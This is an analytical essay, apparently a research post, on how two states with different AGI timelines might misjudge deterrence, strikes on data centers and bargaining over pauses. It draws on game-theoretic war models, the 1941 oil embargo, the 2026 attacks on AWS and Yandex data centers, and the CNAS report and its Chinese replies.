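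Japan imported more than 90% of its oil. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security organization, Japan had stockpiled about 54 million barrels, including 29 million for the navy. At the 1939 import rate of 30.6 million barrels a year, the full stockpile would last about 21 months. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) similarly estimates eighteen to twenty-four months, or less if Japan expanded its military operations. JACAR's *Data commentary*, from a Japanese archive center, describes growing fear in the army that the country would run out of resources. In September the war minister told students to economize.

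The oil reserves also limited how long Japan could wait before deciding. A year of negotiations would have left its navy with much less fuel for a war if the talks failed. Jervis argues that Japan's leaders expected their position to erode drastically if they did not fight, so they did not think they could keep a tolerable status quo. They attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, less than five months after the freeze. B would face a similar pressure after A's strike. If B expects the race to end in two years, a response that takes eighteen months to prepare will come too late to make much difference.

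The comparison has serious weaknesses. First, Roosevelt didn't make the attacker's supposed error. He knew how important oil was to Japan, which is why he didn't want to cut it off completely. If anyone in Washington resembled A, it was Acheson, who expected a total freeze not to lead to war. The case better fits two of Jervis's other hypotheses, that agents sometimes go beyond their instructions and that foreigners tend to think a government's actions are more coordinated than they are. Officials in Tokyo understood that the freeze had become an embargo, but they couldn't easily tell how much of it Roosevelt had intended.

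Oil reserves are also far easier to measure than progress towards AGI. Officials in both capitals could count barrels and arrive at roughly the same date, whereas A and B disagree by eighteen years about when the threshold will come. The United States could have resumed oil shipments if Japan had made concessions, but A can't give B back its six months, even if it compensates B for the damage.

Most importantly, a better understanding might not have prevented the war. Jervis argues against explaining Pearl Harbor with what he calls the *spiral model*, in which states with bridgeable differences exaggerate each other's hostility and make it worse by responding with threats. He argues this because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up on dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed. An article in Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives,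 also rejects the claim that Roosevelt pushed Japan into war, and points to the Japanese high command's own plans to seize the resources of Southeast Asia. The embargo is reasonable evidence that a deadline can hurry a state into a war it was already considering, but weak evidence that misunderstanding the value of lost time can cause a war between states that would otherwise have stayed at peace.

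### The data center attacks of 2026

The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers and the Ukrainian attacks on Yandex's are the real events that physically most resemble A's strike, but the governments involved gave reasons unrelated to AGI.

After the March attack on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, hosts American military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS would not comment on the claim. An Air Force contractor said classified work stays in facilities reserved for the US government, but some contractors' data might have been affected. TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* quotes the Fars news agency, which said the attack was meant to identify the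 sites' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities".

The March strikes disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service across the Gulf. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, AWS concluded in September that it could not restore access to data stored only at two of the damaged sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere. The planned Stargate campus in the Emirates is reportedly under review.

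In July the Guards announced another attack on Amazon in Bahrain. They called it a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran was at war and had an obvious interest in exaggerating the damage.

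Ukraine's attacks began on October 8, after Russia had spent a month bombing Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications. Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) reported that one of the Russian attacks cut off the internet for 100,000 households. Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex sites in four days, shutting down those at Sasovo and Vladimir and part of the third, in the Kaluga region. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was responding "in mirror-like fashion", according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). Ukraine later hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

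Sasovo was the most important site for AI. In 2021 Yandex said the site held two of the three supercomputers on which the company trains its language model, YandexGPT. NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company* reports that Yandex would not say after the attack whether they had been damaged. Yandex's shares fell 3%. IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports that the company called data centers its "iron heart", but it was talking about the everyday services that depend on them. The Kremlin told data center operators to prepare for more drones, and Russian businesses reportedly discussed building data centers in friendly countries.

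There is no public evidence that anyone on either side valued these attacks as a delay to AGI. The closest assessment comes from Connor Martin, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, who expects the Ukrainian strikes to have minimal effect on the global race but to set back Russian AI, because Russia will struggle to replace the American chips in Yandex's supercomputers. Martin does not estimate the setback in months. Help Net Security describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which rival countries try to degrade each other's computing power, electricity and water supplies. The model is qualitative and doesn't put a value on delay either.

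Even a Russian official with a two-year timeline might not have thought the loss was decisive. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China. If that is right, Russia has almost no chance of reaching AGI first on such a short timeline, with or without Yandex's supercomputers. Sberbank, which develops its own models and has reason to sound competitive, claims that the lag is only six to nine months. With that lag, the race-position formula implies that a three-month delay would lower a Russian program's chance of beating a single leader by about 7 percentage points. No Russian official is known to have done this calculation. Ukraine isn't a contender in the race, so slowing Yandex would not improve its own position.

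Neither set of attacks is therefore good evidence of the mismatch between A and B. Russia and Ukraine were already destroying each other's refineries, ports and warehouses, and Russia's known reactions to the Yandex strikes do not suggest that it thought it had lost something far more important than these. Better evidence would be a much harsher response to losing a data center than to losing an equally expensive refinery, together with some sign that the two governments had different timelines.

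But the attacks make it more plausible that a government might destroy AI infrastructure without thinking much about AI. They also show how hard it can be to infer a motive from the damage. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory whose customers include the Russian defense industry. When the Kyiv Independent published *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, it could not yet tell whether Ukraine had aimed at the data center, the factory or both. Zelenskyy's explanation made the aim clearer. Such an explanation would help A less, because B would expect even a state that wanted dominance to claim limited aims.

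## When the attacker thinks a strike decisive and the target thinks it minor

Now suppose that State A is six months ahead and State B attacks it. A still expects the threshold in twenty years, and B still expects it in two. In the table of paired timelines, the attacker in this case values a six-month delay at 34 points and the target values it at 4. Much of the danger arises before the strike, because A has little idea how badly B wants to slow it down.

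### A deterrent set too low

Suppose A announces that it will answer any attack on its data centers with reprisals that would set the attacker back 10 points. A assumes that B values delay as A does, and so would gain only 4 points from a strike. A therefore thinks the threat is more than enough to deter B. But B expects to gain 34 points, so it would come out 24 points ahead even if it were certain of the reprisals.

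In general, a threat deters if *p* × *C* > *G*, where *C* is the harm the target threatens, *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the target will carry out the threat, and *G* is the attacker's expected gain. If B thinks there is an even chance of reprisals, A has to threaten more than 68 points of harm. B may not believe a threat of that size, because it can see that A considers a six-month delay minor. Raising *C* therefore tends to lower *p*.

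A would do better to threaten to set B's own AI program back by six months, because that would cancel B's gain under any forecast. If A also imposes the 10 points of other harm, B should not strike if it thinks the chance of this response is above 77%. A believes that B would gain only 4 points, so it would expect a 29% chance to deter B, and it might not try very hard to convince B that it would respond.

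Between nuclear powers, *C* may be far higher than 10 points. Wildeford and Delaney, in their article on sabotage, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If B counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 points, even a 4% chance of one outweighs a gain of 34. Threats that A made for reasons unrelated to AI might therefore keep it safe. But if B plans a quiet cyberattack that kills nobody, it may well put the chance of nuclear war at only 1%, which brings the expected loss back to 10 points.

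A could also reduce B's gain from an attack by protecting its program. If A spread its work over enough sites that the same attack delayed it by six weeks instead of six months, B's expected gain would fall from 34 points to about 7. The 10-point threat would then be large enough to deter B, as long as B was confident that A would carry it out. But A estimates that the protection would save it only 3 points, and only if the attack took place. If A thinks there is a 5% chance of that, it should value the protection at 0.15 points, which is too little to justify building many spare data centers.

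Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Resilience works against an attacker with any timeline, but a government with a long timeline would have to justify the expense on other grounds, such as insurance against power cuts and ordinary hackers.

A has little reason to build defenses or to negotiate. Negotiating would mean giving something up to avoid a small loss that it doesn't expect to suffer. Skeptical leaders also haven't seen a demonstration of AGI comparable to a nuclear test. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) expects AGI to develop like other "non-kinetic" innovations (those that don't physically destroy things), although strategists often compare it with nuclear weapons.

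### Threats that the target does not believe

B could try to avoid having to attack by warning A first, as MAIM proposes. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such warnings would work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival that objects to the whole process has no obvious point at which to draw a line. Governments also regard training an AI system as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. A may think B is bluffing, and B may be deterred by the risk of escalation. To go ahead, B would need to be very confident that AI was about to become decisive.

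A doesn't believe B's threat because A can't see why B would risk a war for 4 points. The threat is sincere, but A can't tell that without knowing B's timeline.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Wildeford and Delaney are holding MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project in response to an imminent threat rather than an attack, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The target doesn't need to know who was responsible either, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that an unclear limit can deter, citing American generals who have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The generals haven't said how destructive the attack would have to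 be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

The power grid is a favorable example for the argument because everyone understands why a country would fight over it. An unclear limit is much harder to respect if the target can't see why the other side cares. A could stay well away from B's power stations without guidance, but would have no reason to think a larger training run was comparable.

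Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify the limits by talking and, if that fails, through small acts of sabotage meant as warnings. Sabotage can delay the target without the target knowing who did it or why, but it works as a warning only if the target knows both. If B secretly corrupts one of A's training runs, A's engineers may blame a software fault, or the police may blame criminals. B would then have gained a few weeks without warning A.

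A might also fail to recognize an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja propose as the line. A company could approach it by raising the share of research that AI does from 80% to 95% and then to 100%. B would see a bid for dominance, but A, which expects nothing dramatic for twenty years, might see only a more productive company and not even ask for a report.

The pace of the recursion affects whether A could learn in time. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. In that case, B could begin with small acts of sabotage and explain each one, and A might gradually realize that B was serious. If B expected the process to take weeks, it would have a reason to skip the warnings.

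Hendrycks and Khoja also say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. If so, this mismatch may be rare between those two countries. But alert analysts can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, and ministers can ignore their analysts.

Wildeford and Delaney have the stronger case on whether a warning would change the target's behavior, but their objection gives A little reason to feel safe. B may still carry out a threat that A dismisses as a bluff, because A's disbelief doesn't reduce the 34 points B expects to gain. That disbelief may even make an attack more likely, since B has tried a warning and A has ignored it.

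### Three explanations for the same damage

After the strike, A's leaders have to work out why B took such a risk for what they regard as a small gain. They might decide that B was attacking the civilian economy, because data centers serve banks, hospitals and shops, and the public would notice the outages long before anyone noticed a delay to research. A would then probably respond with sanctions or an attack on B's industries.

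Alternatively, A might think that B's talk of AGI was a pretext for holding back A's technology in general, or for preparing for a war over territory by disabling computers that A's armed forces need. If A believed this, it would move ships and troops to the places it thought B wanted. B, which had no such plan, could mistake the deployment for preparations to attack.

A might also conclude that B knows AGI is near. A would then question its own scientists, tighten security and probably speed up its program.

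An exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* shows how much the response to an attack can depend on the explanation for it. Participants advised the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The analogy is limited because the participants didn't know who had attacked, while A knows who attacked but is unsure why. But like A, they had to choose a response before they could be confident of the explanation.

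A could narrow the possible explanations by looking at what B hit. If B destroyed the clusters that train A's best models and left nearby cloud servers alone, B probably wasn't trying to hurt shoppers. A demand for both countries to stop autonomous AI research would also be evidence against a pretext, but weak evidence, since a state with a hidden aim could make the same demand. If B had also been moving chips from its own paying customers to a single research project, that would be better evidence that B expects AGI soon.

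### How an attack can shorten the target's timeline

The strike shows that the attacker takes seriously the possibility that AGI could arrive early. How far the target should revise its own forecast depends on whether the attacker has good evidence for that view.

Suppose that before the attack A thought there was a 10% chance that AGI was two years away and a 90% chance that it was twenty. If AGI is near, B's scientists or spies have probably seen signs of it, so A puts the chance of an attack at 30%. If AGI is distant, B might still attack by mistake or for another reason, and A puts the chance at 10%. By Bayes' rule, an attack raises A's estimate of the chance that AGI is near from 10% to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), or 25%.

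This also changes what A thinks it has lost. A's average loss from the six-month delay was 7 points when it saw a 10% chance of an early threshold, and it rises to 11.5 points at 25%. A might send a mild protest in the first week and then decide, after its intelligence services have reconsidered, that the loss was serious. B could easily mistake A's later response for a new dispute.

If A thinks B's leaders have panicked, it should think them equally likely to attack whether AGI is near or distant, and its estimate should stay at 10%. A has some reason to suspect panic, because it is ahead and its companies ought to know more than B's. But A's ministers may not know what those companies know, and B's spies could have read results that a company had not yet shown to A's government.

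Once A is alarmed, it may concentrate its chips and researchers in one project, which could offset much of the lost computing power. Even a modest increase in speed would cancel the delay. Suppose B's forecast is right and A had 24 months of work left. The strike raises that to 30, but if A then works 25% faster, it still finishes on the original date. If A's forecast is right and it had 240 months left, the strike raises that to 246, and A needs to work only 2.5% faster.

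With A working 10% faster after the strike, it reaches the threshold about three months late if B's timeline is right, but sixteen months early if A's is. In the second case, B's attack would have brought forward the event it was meant to postpone, as the raid on Osirak may have done for an Iraqi bomb. These figures assume that A keeps up the faster pace until it reaches the threshold, which is easier for two years than for twenty. Still, an attacker has to consider how badly a strike could turn out if the attacker's short timeline is wrong.

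B could reduce this risk by hiding its involvement, so that A learned nothing about B's beliefs. But B would then lose the chance to warn A about what it wanted stopped. If B sabotages openly, it gives that warning but may persuade A that the technology is worth a national effort.

### A small delay and a harsh response

B may expect a mild response because it knows that A has a long timeline. This would be a serious mistake, because the 4 points cover only the loss of A's position in the race. A would also count the deaths, the damage to property and the violation of its territory. None of these depends on when AGI arrives, and a missile that kills thirty technicians at a data center is as much an attack on the country as one that kills thirty workers elsewhere.

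A would also worry about its reputation. If it did not respond to the attack, other rivals might decide that they could safely bomb its ports or factories. Looking weak could harm A far more than losing six months, and B's estimate of the delay would not include that harm.

If A fears repeated strikes, even the delay itself can look serious. On its twenty-year timeline, A loses 4 points from one strike. If B attacks every other year until the threshold, ten six-month delays add up to five years, and A loses 36 points under the race-position formula, slightly more than the value B placed on a single strike. A may therefore retaliate severely over a minor delay to prevent nine more strikes.

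Some compromises are easier when the target thinks the delay is minor. A government that doesn't think it has lost the race has time to wait for an investigation, and it can accept money for damaged equipment without feeling that it has given up its chance of winning. Whether it compromises depends on how many people died and how angry the public is.

### The CNAS report and the Chinese replies

*Superpowers and AGI* is one of the few detailed discussions by a former official of attacking a rival to keep it from AGI. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. A week after the report appeared on August 27, 2026, news outlets were running headlines that he wanted to bomb Chinese data centers.

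The report's nine recommendations do not include a strike. The relevant one is for the United States to run a scenario exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others are to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and to set up diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda.

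*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from Stokes's discussion of policy options. He says a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his description of missiles and bombs as the final option, "the most dangerous" and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. He also warned that bombing would cross a major threshold. Stokes wants the government to study an attack, including its dangers, but does not advise one.

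Both articles wrongly claim that the report treats AGI as inevitable. CNAS says that it makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will emerge. The report considers what the two countries would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, so it is not evidence that Stokes or anyone in Washington expects AGI soon. It describes how the United States might behave if it came to expect that.

CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If Washington became convinced that China was about to reach AGI while Beijing still thought it was building useful industrial software, Washington would be close to B's position and Beijing to A's. The match is imperfect because China would have the leading program in this scenario and would probably understand its own system better than American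 spies did.

The report also gives reasons to doubt that an attack would be worth the risk. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. In the race formula, this lowers *W*, the winner's advantage. If *W* is 0.3, B's gain from the six-month delay falls from 34 points to about 10, and a threat that looked far too weak becomes nearly adequate. CNAS adds that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, which would make it hard to choose when to intervene.

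The American government may not be the side with the short timeline. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how key members of the Biden administration became concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and how policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. But the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* claims that in 2025 only a handful of people across all three branches of government understood what was going on. The group has short timelines, so it may partly mean that few officials agreed with it. Both accounts could be accurate if a few influential officials were alarmed and most of the government wasn't. In that case, an election or a new adviser could change how Washington values a delay.

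The Chinese replies to Stokes included little about when AGI might arrive. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It described the report as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology were turning into fantasies of force. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if countries could label one another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids strategic threats. These complaints concern civilians, American motives and the fear of further attacks, which A's 4 points leave out.

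*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), came closer to a statement about timelines. It objected that the report used an unrealized technological hypothesis to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and said this would push technological competition straight into a hot war. A reader with a long timeline would naturally make that objection, but so would one who expected AGI in two years and still thought bombing data centers was unjustified.

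Global Times didn't suggest that the Americans might know AGI was close, and had no reason to, since a report that assumes imminent AGI for the sake of argument contains no new evidence about the date. A real attack would be better evidence, because the attacker would be risking nuclear war because of its forecast.

Newspaper replies are also weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe. Global Times writes partly for foreign readers and has good reason to emphasize civilian harm. It noted that CNAS has close ties to the American government and warned that Stokes's ideas might become policy, a concern that officials in Beijing may well share. If any of them also suspected that Washington knew AGI was near, they probably would not say so in an editorial.

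## Why different valuations could permit a bargain, and why it may fail

A and B misread each other because they value six months of AI progress differently, but the same difference makes a trade possible. A, which expects the threshold in twenty years, would lose little by giving up months. B, which expects it in two, would concede a lot to keep its own months or to take some of A's.

### Two trades

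Suppose each government values reaching the threshold first at 100, so that a percentage point in the race-position formula is worth 1. B has a six-month lead, and A is threatening to strike. A expects to gain 4 from the strike and lose 2 in weapons and diplomatic trouble, for a net gain of 2. B would lose 34. If B instead gives up something outside AI that is worth 10 to both of them, such as a disputed fishing ground, A ends up 8 better off than it would with the strike, and B ends up 24 better off. Both would prefer any concession worth between 2 and 34 to the strike.

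Now let A have the lead and B make the threat. B expects to gain 34 from a strike that costs it 10, a profit of 24, while A expects to lose 4. A can't settle this dispute by offering a fishing ground, because it would give up at most 4 to avoid the strike and B wants at least 24. But A could instead halt its program for six months in return for a payment of 7. B would get the same delay and come out 27 ahead, rather than 24. A would lose 4 and receive 7, leaving it 3 better off than if B had never threatened it. Any price between 4 and 10 makes the pause better than the strike for B and leaves A no worse off than if there had been no threat.

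If B had no means of attacking, it would pay up to 34 for the pause. But B can impose the delay itself with a strike that costs 10, so it won't pay more than that. This gives A a new reason to defend its data centers. If the defenses doubled the cost of a strike to 20, A could charge up to 20 for a pause.

### The bargaining range

The standard theory of such bargains comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. In general, if one state would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost it *c*₁ and its opponent *c*₂, both prefer peace whenever that state gets a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. The width of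 this bargaining range is *c*₁ + *c*₂, the total cost of fighting. Fearon asks why states so often fail to find a settlement inside it.

In the first trade, some concessions would be acceptable to both governments even if they shared a forecast. If both expected the threshold in twenty years, any concession between 2 and 4 would work, and if both expected it in two years, any concession between 32 and 34 would. Either range is 2 wide, which equals A's own losses from carrying out the strike, and the disagreement widens the range by another 30.

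In the second trade, the disagreement narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Fearon points out that if both states in his example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. B and A have a milder version of this problem, since B expects to gain much more from a strike than A expects to lose. No ordinary concession can cover the difference, so the deal has to give B the months of delay themselves.

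States could in principle bargain over superintelligence even though only one of them can have it first. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that an indivisible prize is not an obstacle separate from the commitment problem. If war would give a state a 60% chance of the prize, a lottery could give it the same chance without the destruction, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. States that agreed to share the benefits of superintelligence would face a similar difficulty, because whoever built it could keep them.

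### Who gains by claiming that AGI is near

Each government knows its own forecast and has reasons to lie about it. The forecast it wants its rival to believe depends on what it wants from the rival.

| Position | Timeline it wants to be seen to have | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target trying to deter a strike | Short | Retaliation for a loss of 34 is more believable than for a loss of 4. |
| Target haggling over the price of being left alone | Long | A government that would lose only 4 won't pay more than 4. |
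| Attacker demanding a concession | Short | The target has to offer more than a strike would bring. |
| State selling a pause | Short | It can ask for more compensation. |
| State buying a pause, with no threat to strike | Long | The seller will expect less. |
| Leader that fears an attack | Long | Its rival has less reason to hurry. |

As the target in the first trade, B wants to seem to have a short timeline when it is deterring A and a long one when it is haggling, so A can't learn much from what B says. Fearon proves a version of this for a game in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If statements don't themselves affect payoffs, the other state will say whatever leads to the smallest demand, so the first state ignores it and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not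 tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Ignorance of this kind can cause a strike even when a small concession would prevent it. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to have a two-year or a twenty-year timeline. If A demands a concession of just under 4, B will agree on either timeline. If A demands 20, B will agree only on the short one, and otherwise A will strike for a net gain of 2. The larger demand brings A an average of 11, so A makes it. A should do the same whenever it sees more than an 11% chance that B has a short timeline. The strike then happens only if B shares A's long timeline, in which case both governments think six months are worth little. A could make a smaller demand after a refusal, but if B expected that, it would refuse the large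 one on either timeline.

A government can make its claims more believable by doing something it wouldn't do if it were bluffing. Fearon's examples include mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that a leader would be embarrassed to break. Moving chips from paying customers to one research project would be convincing evidence that a government expects AGI soon, but it would also speed up the project and look like the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to punish. Fearon warns that signals of this kind don't remove the risk of war and may increase it.

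Evidence that AGI is near may be impossible to share safely. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Fearon argues that the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them about its army's quality, and that explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Similarly, a company that had found a way to build AGI could convince a skeptical foreign government by showing it the method, but the government could then copy the method. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's findings.

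### Disagreement without secrets

Secrets probably explain only part of the gap between timelines, since forecasters who read the same papers and benchmark results still disagree by decades. Fearon allows that military analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, but he calls this bounded rationality. Under his strict definition, fully rational people with the same evidence would agree.

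Other political scientists drop that requirement. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) model two nations that start with different *priors* (beliefs held before seeing the evidence) about who would win. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accept that the mathematics is consistent but reject Smith and Stam's case for abandoning the usual assumption of common priors. In a later defense of the model, Smith and Stam (2006) treat different priors as a fundamental potential cause of war.

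Timelines seem to be a good example of differing priors. People who expect an intelligence recursion and people who expect slow diffusion often disagreed widely before the latest results, and each group can interpret those results as consistent with its own view. Smith and Stam also find that disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, possibly because both sides learn how strong they are during a long war. They would learn much less about when AGI will arrive from a strike on a data center.

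Whether A will sell B a pause also depends on why they disagree. If they have different priors, A can accept B's payment of 7 and think it has made an easy profit. But if B's forecast might rest on stolen laboratory results, B's willingness to pay so much for six months is evidence that the threshold is near, and A may raise its price or refuse to sell.

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay use this kind of inference to attack a popular explanation of war, that states fight because both expect to do well. They illustrate it with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can bet on who has the higher one, but only if both agree, and the bet costs each a small fee. Alice shouldn't bet with a 4, even though it seems to give her the better chance. Bob wouldn't bet with a 3 or less, so if he accepts, he has at least a 4 and she can at best tie. The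 same reasoning applies to Bob. Once both know that neither will bet with a 4, they shouldn't bet with a 5 either. A 6 could then only tie with another 6, and each would lose the fee, so nobody ever bets.

The same reasoning should make two states reconsider when they find that both are willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay prove that it does, provided that war requires both sides to stand firm and either can choose a settlement instead. They extend the result to some kinds of bounded rationality and differing priors, but identify conditions under which it does not hold.

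Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that no state can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They return to the game in which one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the second state has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. The first state can offer 60% of the prize, which either type of opponent accepts, or 30%, which only a weak one accepts. The low offer is better for the first state unless it thinks the opponent is more than 60% likely to be strong. War therefore breaks out exactly when the first state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the second is strong.

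Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answer that when either side can start a war, wars can happen without mutual optimism and mutual optimism can exist without war. For strikes on AI programs, Slantchev and Tarar have the stronger argument about the 2007 result, because a strike doesn't need the target's consent. But Fey and Ramsay's 2011 point also applies. In the first trade, for example, B is very pessimistic about a strike, yet A may attack if B refuses its demand.

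### Promises that expire at the threshold

Even governments that knew each other's forecasts might not trust each other to keep a bargain. Powell notes that Britain became more certain in 1939 of what Hitler wanted, and that this made war more likely because Britain was unwilling to satisfy him. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that broken promises are a bigger danger than secrets.

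In Fearon's model of preventive war, one state is about to become stronger. It would like to promise moderation so that its rival doesn't attack now, but both know that it will be able to demand more later. Suppose its chance of winning a war is about to rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, war would cost the rival *c*, and δ is the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. The rival attacks if:

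δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

The rival, B, attacks because it expects to dislike the peace it will have to accept. It could therefore have a motive to strike even if it were certain that A would never use AGI to attack anyone.

Powell gives a simpler condition for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) in a single period. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points, but if it would destroy only 5%, a shift of just over 5 points is enough. Promises are therefore harder to rely on when an attack would destroy less of what is at stake.

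Suppose AGI will eventually move 40 points of advantage to the leader, fighting would destroy 5% of the value in dispute, and the two governments can renegotiate every year. If the whole shift happens within one year, as a government with a short timeline may expect, no promise can compensate the other side for it. If it is spread evenly over twenty years, only 2 points move each year and the governments can adjust their bargain as they go. A, with the longer timeline, would therefore think ordinary diplomacy was enough, while B would think it could soon no longer rely on A's promises. This comparison exaggerates the temptation to strike, because fighting in these models settles the dispute permanently, whereas a strike on an AI program only delays it by months.

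A's promises in the first trade are no more reliable. After B hands over the fishing ground, A would still gain 2 from a strike, so it can make the same threat again six months later. If A does this every six months until B's expected threshold, B faces four demands. By conceding 10 each time, B would lose 40, more than it would lose from a single strike. Conceding would also show other states that threats against B work. B could make its concessions in instalments that stop if A attacks, but it may do better to make a strike slightly worse for A. Because A gains only 2 from a strike, an added loss of more than 2 would leave it worse off for striking.

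What B offers matters too, because some concessions make the next threat stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell shows that a series of concessions needn't end in war if each one shifts power only a little. Conceding a mountain pass that suddenly gives its new owner a military advantage is more dangerous. Giving A advanced chips might cause a similar jump in A's power.

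### Selling a pause to a buyer who expects cheating

The price of 7 is based on A stopping work. If B pays in advance and A might continue in secret, B should prefer the pause to a strike only if it is at least 91% sure that A will comply. Paying afterwards lowers that threshold only to 89%, because B would still give up the strike's profit of 24 by waiting.

Inspections could provide the missing confidence, but the two governments would disagree about how strict they should be. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of revenge doesn't deter them, because the victim would be dead. B sees cheating in much the same way, since six months could decide the race permanently. A thinks 4 points are at stake, so it may consider inspectors in its most secret laboratories disproportionate.

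If A really has a long timeline, it needs little monitoring. When payment comes after the pause, cheating saves A the 4 points it would lose by pausing but risks the 7 it is owed, so a chance of being caught above 57% is enough to deter cheating. But if A secretly expects the threshold in two years, it would lose 34 points by pausing honestly, and it would agree to pause for 7 only if it planned to cheat. A's willingness to accept a low payment should therefore worry B unless B already has good evidence that A's timeline is long.

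A also has reason to distrust B, which may demand another six months from a stronger position once the pause has levelled the race. A's ministers would also have to persuade companies whose founders may put the loss from the pause at 34. Powell describes a related problem in which leaders reject a settlement that would be better for their country because fighting improves their own chances of staying in power. A government that appeared to have sold its companies' lead to a foreign rival could easily lose office.

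### Root's models of mutual sabotage

Root's sabotage game does not allow these trades. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can make a binding promise, and each does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what the other does. Root finds that repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes both make the competition worse. Repetition often helps players cooperate because they can punish cheating later, but Fearon's gunslinger example shows why this may fail when one betrayal can end the game.

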